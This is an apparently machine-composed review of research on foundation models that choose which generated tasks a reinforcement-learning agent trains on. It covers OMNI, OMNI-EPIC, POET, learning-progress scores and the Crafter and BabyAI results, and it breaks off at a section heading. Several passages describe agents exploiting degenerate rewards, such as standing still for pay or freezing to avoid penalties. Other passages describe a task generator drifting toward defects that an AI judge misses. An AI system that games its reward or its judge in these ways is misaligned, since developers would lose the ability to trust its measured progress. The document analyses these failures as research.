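# Foundation models as judges of which generated tasks an agent should train on

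## How a foundation model comes to choose an agent's training tasks

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a simulated world with its own rules, starting states and reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a cycle in which the agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before it picks again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The environment also returns a number, the reward, with each observation, and training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of these rewards. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". Training pushes the agent towards higher reward, however people describe the task.

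A curriculum is the order in which an agent meets its tasks. Each task consists of a goal in some environment and a way to tell whether the agent reached it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, describes two problems with keeping difficulty fixed while the learner changes. Tasks that are too hard make training unstable or keep it from converging, and tasks that are too easy soon stop improving the agent. Designing a better sequence by hand takes expertise, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* that designers have to supply it again for every new domain.

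In open-ended training, software keeps generating new tasks as the agent improves. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges, but both novelty and learnability are hard to guarantee.

### Why something has to choose

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data. The relevant ones here are language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. Language models can write programs, and a simulated world is a program, so *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the world, its rules and its reward in Python. Python can express any computation, so in principle this approach can produce any environment that a computer can simulate, though in practice the system wrote code for one physics simulator.

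The size of that space is also a problem. Faldor and colleagues warn that a search through it may endlessly produce tasks that are trivial, redundant or too complex to teach the agent anything, and in their system every task that goes through requires a training run. Filtering by difficulty removes only some of these, because a task can be suitably difficult and still be pointless. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent stuck indefinitely rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, able to learn each one but never moving on to anything else. The generator therefore needs a judge to choose among its tasks, and in OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and several later systems that judge is a foundation model.

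### The loop, step by step

OMNI-EPIC has the fullest version of the loop, and other systems mostly omit or replace parts of it. First, a language model takes a few past tasks, both successes and failures, and generates a plain-language description of the next one. For example, it might propose that a robot cross a bridge with moving segments. Another language model call turns this description into code. One function puts the robot at the near end, another moves the segments and applies the physics, a third gives reward for progress across the bridge, and a fourth ends the attempt if the robot falls off. If the code fails to compile, the system sends the error message back to the model for repair, and it drops the task after five failed repairs.

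A foundation model then judges whether the new task is interesting by comparing the task and its code with the most similar tasks in the archive, the growing store of past tasks. The prompt explains "interesting" with words like "novel", "surprising" and "worthwhile". If the model judges the task interesting, the robot trains on it; otherwise, the generator proposes another. After training, a success detector checks whether the robot completed the task. If it did, the task joins the archive as a success. If not, the model that wrote the code gets a limited number of chances to change the reward or simplify the world. If the robot still fails, the task enters the archive as a failure. The generator then reads from the archive again to propose the next task.

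Here a foundation model decides what task to propose, what to reward, whether the task is interesting, and what counts as success. The compile check doesn't require this kind of judgment, because it only tests whether the code runs.

A verdict on the bridge before training is a prediction, because the robot hasn't practised on it yet, while a verdict after training is a measurement based on the robot's attempts. A prediction takes only a call or two to a model. A measurement requires a training run but can correct a wrong prediction, at least when the judge has accepted a bad bridge, since the run may show that the bridge was bad. If the judge refuses a good bridge, the robot never tries it, so there are no attempts that could reveal the mistake.

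Systems combine the two differently. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) accepts any new world that compiles and runs without errors in a short trial, without using a model to judge whether it is interesting. The agent's success rates then determine which worlds it revisits and which ones the generator builds on. Eurekaverse (Liang and colleagues) screens its obstacle courses with fixed limits on terrain height, then feeds training statistics back to the model that writes the courses.

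"Measurement" is slightly too strong a word, however, because the measuring instrument is often itself a model or something a model wrote. In OMNI-EPIC, the component that writes the environment also writes the success check. Faldor and colleagues argue that this check is less open to exploitation than the reward because the agent never trains on it. That seems right when an agent stumbles on a loophole in the reward, but the check doesn't help if the model misread the task and wrote the same misreading into both the reward and the check.

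*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a game-playing agent built around Google's Gemini model. Gemini sets tasks that are likely to be achievable from the current state of the game, then rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers tuned the rating prompt to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The score is still a model's judgment, but it is based on an actual attempt.

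### Four ways for a bridge to be a bad task

Suppose the robot can already walk and has learned to cross one ordinary bridge with small gaps. The generator now proposes another bridge, and this new task can be defective in four ways. A false acceptance occurs when the judge lets a defective task through.

| Defect | The bridge | What training would show |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | It is flat and has no gaps | Success from the first attempt, and no improvement |
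| Unsolvable | It has a gap wider than the robot can jump | No success, however long training lasts |
| Redundant | It is the bridge the robot already knows, in another colour | Success, perhaps after brief practice, and almost no new skill |
| Degenerately rewarded | The reward function pays the robot for standing at the near end | Rising reward, and a robot that never crosses |

The defects are harder to spot than they appear in the table. Trivial bridges are the easiest to identify, but whether a bridge is trivial depends on the learner, since a flat bridge is a good task for a robot that can't yet walk. Unsolvable bridges are harder to identify. A robot that repeatedly fails to cross a gap may never be able to cross it, or may succeed after another day of practice. No finite amount of training can show for certain which is true, so the judgment also requires reasoning about what the robot's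 legs can do.

A task's redundancy depends on everything the agent has done before, so it can't be seen in the results of that task alone. It also comes in degrees. Faldor and colleagues count variation in colour as useful, because an agent that sees through a camera may fail in a world that differs only in colour. A robot may therefore learn something from the first repainted bridge, but almost certainly not from the fiftieth.

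A degenerate reward does the most damage because it spoils the evidence needed to notice the other defects. Mitsides and colleagues met a version of this problem in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Their generated worlds inherited the game's own rewards for easy things such as collecting resources or eating. Without an extra incentive, the agent earned these rewards and ignored the goal that the generator had designed. The success rate then looked like that of a task that was too hard, and the generator could not distinguish the two cases. They therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected reward for an episode of the original game.

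The error could also spread to later tasks, because Faldor and colleagues start each new training run from the policy that succeeded on the most similar earlier task. If a faulty success check passes the robot that stands at the near end, the archive will list this bridge as learned. The generator may then build on that entry by proposing a harder bridge, and the robot will start training on it with a policy that stands still.

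### What researchers wrote by hand before

The problem of choosing an agent's training tasks is older than language models that can write simulators. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named it unsupervised environment design, the term the field still uses. A developer supplies an environment with some parameters left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets them to suit the agent's current policy. The paper showed how two obvious algorithms fail. Random settings rarely produce anything with the structure of a maze, and an adversary rewarded when the agent does badly learns to make the maze unsolvable by walling off the goal. The paper's solution adds a second agent and rewards the adversary for the gap between the two agents' scores. An unsolvable maze then earns no reward,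 because both agents fail equally.

A year earlier, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had used a plainer rule. POET trains two-legged walkers on flat, two-dimensional obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, the roughness of the ground. The system begins with level ground. From time to time it takes courses on which the walker scores at least 200, changes their numbers at random to make up to 512 new courses, and runs the parent course's walker on each. A new course passes if the score lies between 50 and 300. Below 50 it is too hard, above 300 too easy. (A score of 230 with the finish line reached counts as solved, so the ceiling is fairly lenient.)

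This is partly measurement and partly prediction. The score comes from a real trial, but it is still a guess that a task with a middling score is worth training on. The guess is deliberate, and Wang and colleagues contrast it with an earlier method that kept a maze only if some current agent could already solve it. That method threw away mazes that an agent could have learned to solve with a little practice.

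The floor of 50 also gives some protection against walkers that do nothing. In POET's world a walker loses 100 points for falling. When Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on three of the hardest courses, the walkers moved forward a bit and then froze in front of the obstacle to avoid the penalty. Their best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, all below the floor. A walker that finished the course would have earned far more. But on a bridge task with a degenerate reward, standing still is the best strategy, and a floor on the score would not filter the task out.

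To limit redundancy, POET ranks the passing courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among present and past courses. The ranking therefore depends on which numbers the designer chose to describe a course. If they include colour, a repainted bridge counts as new, but if they don't, the ranking ignores colour even where it matters.

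In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) conceded that hand-coded features limit the search to possibilities that somebody scripted in advance. Their replacement compares worlds by how the agents rank in them. The system runs every present and past agent in the new world, clips scores that show clear failure or full mastery, and ranks the agents by the clipped scores. A walker that holds one leg up comes last on flat ground and first among tall stumps, so the stumps are a new kind of challenge. Repainting a world leaves the ranking unchanged if the paint affects no agent. This is an elegant way to detect redundant worlds, and it requires no knowledge of the domain. But it requires running every agent in each candidate world, and it doesn't show whether a world's differences are worth learning.

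None of this carries over easily to worlds that a model writes from scratch. A band from 50 to 300 makes sense when every course shares one reward function, but if each task has its own, a score of 50 on one bridge isn't comparable to a score of 50 on the next. Dennis and colleagues had already objected that POET's threshold was chosen by hand and that the method wasted computation on courses it then discarded.

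Zhang and colleagues add a more general complaint, that a system optimising a formula for novelty or interest tends to find outputs that satisfy the formula but miss its purpose, such as a stream of superficially different but trivial solutions. They instead asked a foundation model which tasks people would find interesting to learn next, because people write constantly about what interests and bores them, and the model was trained on a great deal of that writing. They call a model in this role a model of interestingness.

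### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Whether a foundation model chooses training tasks well is an empirical question that researchers have studied unevenly. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether a generated environment is correct are well established, while the evaluation of diversity and complexity remains under-researched. Roughly, researchers know how to check that an environment works but know much less about how to check that it is worth training on.

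Theory can establish which tasks would score well on a given measure of learnability, and whether a redundant task could be among them, but not how often a real model misjudges real tasks. Controlled experiments that train one agent with the judge and another without it come closer to measuring this. If the experimenters planted the bad tasks themselves, they also know which ones the judge should have rejected. But the agent trained with the judge can end up better even if the judge accepted many bad tasks, provided the good tasks helped the agent enough.

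Comparisons with people test whether the model's verdicts match human ones. For interestingness, matching human verdicts is close to being correct by definition, because the model is supposed to imitate human taste. For solvability, it is weaker evidence, since people can also misjudge how far a robot jumps. In an audit, somebody looks for defects by reading the code of accepted tasks or watching the trained agent. This is the most direct way to count false acceptances, but it is slow, so samples tend to be small. Reports of long, large runs cover the scale at which these systems are meant to work, and they can reveal what builds up when the archive feeds the generator for hundreds of rounds. But if nobody reviews the tasks in such a run, the only defects recorded are those the system's own checks caught.

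## Theory: measures of learnability and the case for a model of interestingness

The learnability of a task is how much the current agent can improve by training on it. No program can measure this before training, so researchers estimate it from the agent's record of successes and failures. Several formulas do this without a foundation model, but all of them accept some bad tasks. The case for a model of interestingness starts from those tasks.

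### Scores from the agent's own record

An agent's success rate on a task, p, is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. A success band keeps the task if p lies between two chosen limits, say 0.2 and 0.8. POET's rule of 50 to 300 points was a similar band, but on scores instead of success rates. The limits are arbitrary, and every task inside them counts the same.

Regret is the reward that an optimal policy would earn on a task minus the reward that the current policy earns. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, regret is p* − p, where p* is the highest success rate that any policy could achieve and p is the current policy's success rate. An unsolvable task has a p* of 0, so its regret is also 0. Finding p* requires the optimal policy, which developers don't have when they are training the agent.

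Practical methods therefore estimate regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates with an agent that steers a simulated robot through mazes using a range sensor. The test used 2,500 mazes, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo is the agent's best result so far on a maze minus the result it now expects there. This estimate rose slightly with the success rate and showed no correlation with whether the agent solved a maze only some of the time. Positive value loss measures how far results exceed the agent's expectations, and it was so noisy that mastered mazes scored as high as half-learned ones. Methods that relied on these estimates spent much of their training on mazes the agent could already solve.

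Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's poor predictions of its own reward are at fault, rather than the idea of regret. Training went well when they included only solvable mazes and scored each by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This score is close to true regret. When they left unsolvable mazes in, the same score worked badly, because an unsolvable maze has a p of 0 and so gets the highest possible score.

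Their own method scores a maze by p(1 − p), a formula from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so the product is roughly an expected improvement. The score is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.16 keeps the tasks with p between 0.2 and 0.8, and the score ranks the tasks within that band. Agents trained on high-scoring mazes did better on their worst mazes than agents trained with the regret estimates, though the method needs extra trial runs to measure p. Mitsides and colleagues later used the same score to curate their generated worlds.

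### Learning progress

These scores all describe the agent at one moment, whereas learning progress is the recent change in its success rate on a task. The assumption is that the agent will keep improving on tasks where it has just improved. OMNI takes its version of the measure from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for Minecraft.

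At fixed intervals the system tests the agent on every task and corrects the result for luck. If the agent succeeds at rate s, and a policy that acts at random succeeds at rate r, the normalised rate is

(s − r) / (1 − r)

so an agent no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Zhang and colleagues added this step themselves, and found that agents learned more tasks with it than without it.

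The system then updates two moving averages. The fast one moves a tenth of the way towards the new normalised rate, and the slow one moves a tenth of the way towards the fast one. While the agent improves, the slow average lags behind the fast one, and the gap between them measures progress. Once the success rate levels off, the gap closes.

Before taking the gap, the system reweights both averages with the function

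f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), where θ = 0.1

and learning progress is the absolute difference

|f(fast average) − f(slow average)|.

The function leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but lifts 0.1 to 0.5, so a rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. This favours hard tasks that the agent has only just begun to solve. It also compensates for the lag in moving averages. If the success rate on a bridge jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the plain gap between the averages peaks at the ninth test after the jump, whereas the reweighted gap peaks at the second.

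Because the difference is absolute, a falling success rate also counts, so the agent can return to a skill it is losing. But the reweighting weakens this effect for tasks the agent knows well. If the success rate falls from 0.98 to 0.80, the reweighted difference is only about 0.025.

### Six tasks, scored

The success rates in this table are invented. Learning progress is the change between the two rates, without averaging or reweighting. The regret column assumes that somebody knows the best possible success rate, which is 1 for most tasks, 0 for the ledge and 0.5 for the door.

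| Task | Earlier rate | Current rate | Regret | p(1 − p) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bridge | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Bridge with gaps | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.15 |
| "Collect seven balls", once the agent has learned to collect six | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.15 |
| Ledge too high to climb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door that opens by coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
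| Task that pays the robot for standing still | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.20 |

The flat bridge and the ledge score at or near the bottom on every measure. The door ties for the highest score under p(1 − p), which is a mistake. Treating 1 − p as room for improvement assumes that the success rate could reach 1, but no amount of skill raises it above 0.5 at this door. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their score to deterministic worlds, which excludes the door, but a generator that writes arbitrary code can add a coin flip to any task.

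Learning progress on the door is zero because practice doesn't change the odds, but a real system can only measure this approximately. If each success rate comes from ten attempts, two measurements at the door will differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone, which is more than the bridge's real gain of 0.15. With a thousand attempts per measurement, the average difference drops to about 0.02. OMNI's correction for luck works for the door if a random policy also gets through half the time. It won't help much if the robot first has to cross a room to reach the door, because a random policy would rarely get that far.

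Zero is the right learnability score for the ledge, but a task that the agent is about to learn also scores zero until the first success. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles delicate objects well and may only need more attempts to peel an egg for the first time.

None of the scores detects the last two defects. Collecting seven balls has the same learning progress as crossing the bridge with gaps, and a slightly higher p(1 − p). These numbers are accurate, since the agent is getting better at collecting seven balls, but neither measures how different the task is from collecting six.

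The task that rewards standing still has the highest learning progress in the table. The agent is learning quickly, but not what the description asks for. All the scores are computed from counts of successes, so they are all wrong if the check counts standing still as success. Knowing the regret exactly wouldn't help, because standing still is the optimal policy for that reward. OMNI's reweighting would rank the bridge with gaps first (0.11, against 0.09 for standing still and 0.07 for the balls), but only because of the rates invented for this example. If the success rate on the standing-still task had risen from 0.05 to 0.25, its reweighted score would be 0.43, and it would rank first.

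### What learning progress leaves out

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, explain more exactly why a redundant task can score so well. Suppose the aim is an agent that does well across a whole set of tasks at the end of training, with a weight on each task for its importance. Practising one task now is worth the sum of

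- the improvement on that task, times its weight;
- the immediate improvement on all the other tasks, times theirs;
- whatever later training will gain because the agent practised this task first.

Learning progress estimates only the improvement in the first line, and it does so from the agent's past, although the agent has changed since then. Picking the task with the most expected progress is the best choice if all tasks are equally important, practice on one doesn't immediately affect the others, and practice now doesn't affect later learning. A single neural network that learns every task will rarely meet those conditions, and a curriculum would be of little use if it did.

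The analysis explains the tie between the bridge and the balls. Both gain 0.15, but learning to cross gaps may prepare the robot for stairs and moving platforms, while learning to collect a seventh ball mostly helps it collect an eighth. If each "collect N balls" task has the same weight as any other task, the objective rewards an agent for learning to collect one more ball indefinitely. Treating those tasks as redundant requires someone to judge that they are worth less and should have lower weights.

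### The argument for asking a model

Zhang and colleagues use a foundation model to decide which tasks are interesting. They object to formulas for interestingness because of Goodhart's law, which they quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People, however, can recognise an interesting task without a definition of one. If a model has learned this ability from their writing, a developer can use it without defining interestingness.

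This makes a model worth trying, but it doesn't prove that no formula could work. The failure of some formulas is weak evidence that the next one will fail, and a language model is itself a very long formula that nobody wrote by hand. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple alternative that turned task descriptions into vectors and treated tasks in the same cluster as redundant. It performed about as well as their judge when the redundant tasks were numerical repeats, but worse when they were combinations like "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". Such a task has a new description but requires hardly any new skill from an agent that can already do both parts.

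In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) formally define interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect from something. Compression progress is a reduction in the number of bits needed to describe the learner's model plus the data given that model. Their standard example is a television that shows static. A learner that seeks surprise will watch it forever, because static is always unpredictable. But static never gets easier to compress, so by their definition it is boring. The coin-flip door would be boring for the same reason. The seventh ball would presumably be boring too, because a learner that can already describe collecting six needs very few extra bits to describe collecting one more.

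However, somebody has to estimate the progress before the agent trains on the task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber study an idealised version of this problem, in which longer computation reveals ever shorter descriptions of a string. They prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple computing systems were consistent with this. The result gives some theoretical support to learning progress, which also favours tasks on which the agent has recently improved. But it concerns strings and programs, and it predicts from past progress. A newly generated task has no such history, so for now the formula doesn't replace the foundation model as judge.

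### Does human interest match what an agent needs?

OMNI's argument assumes that the model shares people's sense of what is interesting and that this sense suits the agent. The first assumption is uncertain, since *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found that five models chose goals differently from 175 people. The second could be false even if the model imitated people perfectly.

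Herrmann and Schmidhuber expand on this second point. They accept that OMNI works in practice but note that it selects tasks based on what a human would want to learn next. An artificial learner has a different architecture and different prior knowledge, so a task that teaches a person a lot may teach the agent nothing, and vice versa.

How serious this is probably depends on whether the model's judgment relies on knowledge about the world or about people. A wooden pickaxe requires wood whoever makes it, so human writing about the order of such steps should be useful for any learner. But people seldom write about how to stand up, because they learned it before they could read, and a robot may need a lot of practice at it.

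A judge that shares human ideas of what is interesting can misjudge what an agent still has to learn, as happened in one OMNI experiment. The agent received its task as an unordered list of words, so "gather wood" and "collect wood" were as different to it as any other two tasks. Once the agent had learned the first, the judge labeled the second boring. A person would have done the same, but this agent still had to learn that the two phrases meant the same thing. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent had no knowledge of language, the judge changed its verdicts and the agent learned more. The fix was easy, but someone had to notice the problem first. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised such verdicts after being shown that the agent's success rates on synonyms differed, so it may be possible to detect some of these problems automatically.

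Pappalardo and colleagues come closer to a direct test of whether a model's knowledge helps an agent learn. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. Before training, a language model used descriptions of the goals, the learner and the training set-up to estimate how much learning one goal would help with another. The system then gave extra priority to goals on which the agent was progressing and which the model estimated would help with unsolved ones. The model also listed skills the agent should show before a goal is worth attempting. The system could use these lists to choose among goals with no successes yet, which all have a learning progress of zero.

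In one set of runs, only a single target goal mattered. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with the model's estimates reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. For a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the estimates sped up learning but made little difference to the final result. Most of the benefit came from the estimates of which goals help which, with the lists of skills contributing less.

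These gaps are large, but the comparison makes it easy for the model's map to help. When only the target has any weight, learning progress alone can't rank one stepping stone above another, so almost any information about prerequisites would help. Some of the benefit remained when the goals in the map were randomly relabelled, partly because the shuffled map still happened to favour a real prerequisite in the runs that succeeded.

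Open-ended training is more like the other set of runs, in which all 256 goals counted equally. Learning progress beat a success band in those runs, with or without the model. Adding the model's estimates made early learning modestly faster, but final performance was about the same. The advantage lasted only for agents that could call earlier skills as subroutines, which reached an average success rate of 31.3% with the estimates and 25.5% without them.

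So a language model seems to encode some information about what helps an agent learn. But Pappalardo and colleagues described a learner and asked the model which goals would help with which others, not what a person would find interesting. Their results are better evidence for using a model's information about how tasks depend on each other than for using its imitation of human taste.

### Goodhart's law and the judge

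Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the law they cite against formulas also applies to their own judge. They expect any model of interestingness to show pathologies once a system optimises against it. In their example, a generator is fine-tuned to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, and the judge's ratings may then no longer be a reliable guide to which tasks are interesting.

The danger grows as the generator is optimised more strongly against the judge's verdicts. It is very small when the judge sorts a fixed list of tasks, because the list doesn't change in response to the verdicts. OMNI-EPIC's generator proposes another task after each rejection, which is a mild search for something that passes. Suppose the generator can no longer produce good tasks, and the judge wrongly accepts one bad task in twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the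 next twenty proposals passes is 64%. Fine-tuning the generator on the verdicts would be worse, because a task with a defect that the judge misses would be rewarded as much as a good task. If defective tasks are easier to produce, they will become more common.

A model that judges human-written tasks well may still judge generated ones poorly. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, found that how well a model agreed with people about human-written maths problems didn't predict how well it agreed with them about model-generated ones.

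Zhang and colleagues propose that people rate the judge's verdicts and developers fine-tune it on those ratings, repeating the process as often as necessary. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, after the technique of training a model on human preferences, and suggest that feedback from another AI system could serve the same purpose. They leave both ideas to future work, and a published trial of the human version is hard to find. The SIMA 2 developers did something related when they tuned a rating prompt to human preferences, but they used the prompt to rate whether an attempt succeeded, not whether a task was interesting.

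The method should help when the judge drifts away from human taste, but it would do less about the other defects. If the code for a bridge task mistakenly rewards standing still, someone who reads the task's description will probably still find it as interesting as the judge did. The method also wouldn't help where human taste is a poor guide to what the agent needs. If the raters had seen "gather wood" after "collect wood", they would most likely have confirmed the judge's mistake.

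An alternative is to train the judge on the agent's results, so that it learns to predict progress instead of approval. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why this is difficult. Each label may require a full round of training, and it goes out of date as the agent learns. When the agent has trained on a mixture of tasks, it is also hard to tell which ones produced the improvement.

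## Experiments on choosing tasks in a ready-made world: OMNI

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument by training agents with and without the judge in three existing simulated worlds. In Crafter and BabyAI, they fixed the list of tasks in advance, so the judge only sorted it. In AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen, the judge also proposed the tasks and wrote their success conditions. The results date from 2023, and the judge was GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in the other two worlds.

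### From success rates to sampling weights

With a fixed list, OMNI repeats five steps throughout training:

1. The system tests the agent on every task and updates each task's learning progress, the recent change in its success rate.
2. It gives every task a sampling weight, which sets how often the agent will practise it. Tasks with more learning progress get more weight.
3. A foundation model helps sort the tasks into interesting and boring.
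4. The system multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
5. It rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and the agent trains until the next test.

Suppose 100 tasks all show the same learning progress, and 90 of them are repeats of the other ten. Without the judge, the ten distinct tasks get 10% of the practice. If the judge labels all 90 repeats boring, the distinct tasks get about 99%. But if it wrongly accepts nine of the repeats, or 10%, the distinct tasks' share falls to about 52%, and almost half the practice is wasted.

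To sort the tasks in step 3, the system first puts the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", in the interesting set without asking the model. It then prompts the model with that set, presented as tasks the agent does well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. Those that the model rejects, such as "collect 2 wood", go into the boring set. The system then moves the most successful task still unsorted, perhaps "place table", into the interesting set and asks again, repeating this until every task is sorted.

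So the model only removes tasks, and a task counts as interesting if it hasn't been removed by the time its turn comes. Once "collect diamond" has been promoted, the prompt also lists it as something the agent does well, even if the agent has never found a diamond. This false premise is harmless if the aim is to keep one task from each family, but it means the model's judgments aren't always based on what the agent can do.

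The agent gets very little practice on a wrongly rejected task. In the example above, if the judge rejected one of the ten distinct tasks, the agent would practise it about once in 9,000 attempts. But the system still tests the agent on rejected tasks and sorts the whole list again after each test, so with a fixed list there is some evidence of wrong rejections.

### Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent sees the area around it as an image, collects materials and uses them to make tools, which let it collect other materials. Zhang and colleagues removed the enemies and the need to eat. They kept the 15 tasks unrelated to survival and counted these as the interesting tasks.

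They then added two kinds of distractor tasks. The first kind consisted of 90 numerical repeats, such as "collect 7 wood" or "make 3 stone sword", which they defined as boring. The second consisted of 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which stood for everything far beyond the agent's abilities. The system assigned these a success rate of 0 throughout training.

The table gives the number of tasks learned in each of the three worlds. Each figure is the median of ten training runs, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets. A task counts as learned when its success rate reaches 0.2 in Crafter and BabyAI, or 0.6 in AI2-THOR.

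| World | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |
| AI2-THOR (unlimited) | 0 (0–2) | 2 (0–3) | 13 (11–17) |

Uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often, is a weak baseline in Crafter because about 91% of its choices were tasks the agent could never complete. Learning progress alone (the middle column) is a better baseline because it already avoids those tasks, so the judge is the only difference. Adding the judge raised the average success rate from 0.52 to 0.78 on the 15 interesting tasks and from 0.42 to 0.56 on all 105 achievable tasks.

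That second improvement is more surprising, since the judge steered the agent away from 90 of those 105 tasks. Subtracting one median from the other suggests that agents trained with the judge learned roughly 68 of the boring tasks, compared with 46 for agents trained on learning progress alone. They probably learned more of the repeats, despite practising them far less, because an agent that can make an iron pickaxe can usually make a second one, so learning each new skill also meant learning most of its repeats.

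Agents that had almost no practice on repeats such as "collect 5 wood" still learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, which supports calling the repeats redundant. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because Crafter's harder tasks often require the agent to complete an easier one several times, so collecting 5 wood might have been useful practice for placing a table.

### How close the prompt came to the answers

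The experiment shows that removing the repeats helps. It is weaker evidence that the judge can identify interesting tasks, because the prompt nearly gave it the answers.

The Crafter prompt contains three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, so "collect wood", "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are labelled False, meaning boring. Every other task in that example is labelled True, including "collect 2 drink" and "collect 3 drink", because the agent can't yet collect a drink. The other two examples follow the same pattern for iron pickaxes and for placing stone.

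Together, the examples name all 15 interesting tasks and 30 of the 90 repeats. Six of those repeats are labelled False in the same circumstances in which the judge would later evaluate them. For the rest, the judge had to extend the pattern to larger numbers and other materials. A short program that deleted the number from each task and compared the remaining words could have done this perfectly, without any information about what people find interesting. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that clustering matched GPT-3 on numerical repeats.

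The comparison with an oracle has the same limitation. The oracle is a judge that already has the correct labels, so it shows how well an agent could do if the judge made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3 performed nearly as well as the oracle, which suggests that it let few repeats through, since even a handful of false acceptances can take up a lot of the agent's practice time. But the researchers wrote both the labels and the examples that demonstrate them. The result therefore shows that the model reliably applied their definition of boring, but not whether it would have arrived at a good definition on its own.

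Zhang and colleagues made the sorting less mechanical in two variants of the Crafter experiment, adding compound tasks to the repeats in one and synonymous tasks in the other. A compound task joins two others, and deleting a number doesn't reveal that it is redundant. GPT-3 did better than clustering here, which is the best evidence from Crafter that the model does more than match word patterns.

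With synonyms, the judge at first wrongly rejected tasks like "gather wood". Both the synonym and compound-task variants test the judge's ability to recognise that two descriptions amount to the same skill. The agent needed the judge to do this for compound tasks, but for synonyms it led the judge to underestimate how much the agent had left to learn.

### BabyAI

BabyAI is a grid of small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Its tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, and each instruction is one of four types: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. The number of possible sequences is

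4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364.

The world already has plenty of distractors, so none were added. Most of the 1,364 tasks are long and very hard for an agent that learns by trial and error.

GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each set of verdicts, and the prompt again contained three worked examples. These follow the explicit rule that a sequence is boring if it only recombines instructions from tasks the agent does well. For example, "Go to some object, then open some door" is boring for an agent that can do both parts but interesting for one that has never opened a door.

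Under OMNI's way of sorting, the rule means that a task can join the interesting set only if it contains an instruction type that the set doesn't already have. There are only four types, so if GPT-4 followed the rule exactly, at most four of the 1,364 tasks could be interesting at any one time. GPT-4 would then have been doing something close to listing the basic skills, which a program could also have done.

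The agents learned eight tasks with the judge and four without it, but average success was very low in every condition, at 0.0075 with the judge, 0.0059 with learning progress and 0.0047 with uniform sampling. Across 1,364 tasks, the judge's advantage over learning progress amounts to completing about two more tasks perfectly.

The difference is statistically significant, and the low averages mostly reflect how hard the listed tasks are. But with eight tasks learned, the experiment covers only the beginning of a curriculum. The judge's hardest decisions would come later, when an agent has hundreds of skills and most new tasks resemble ones it has already learned.

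### A kitchen in which the model proposes the tasks

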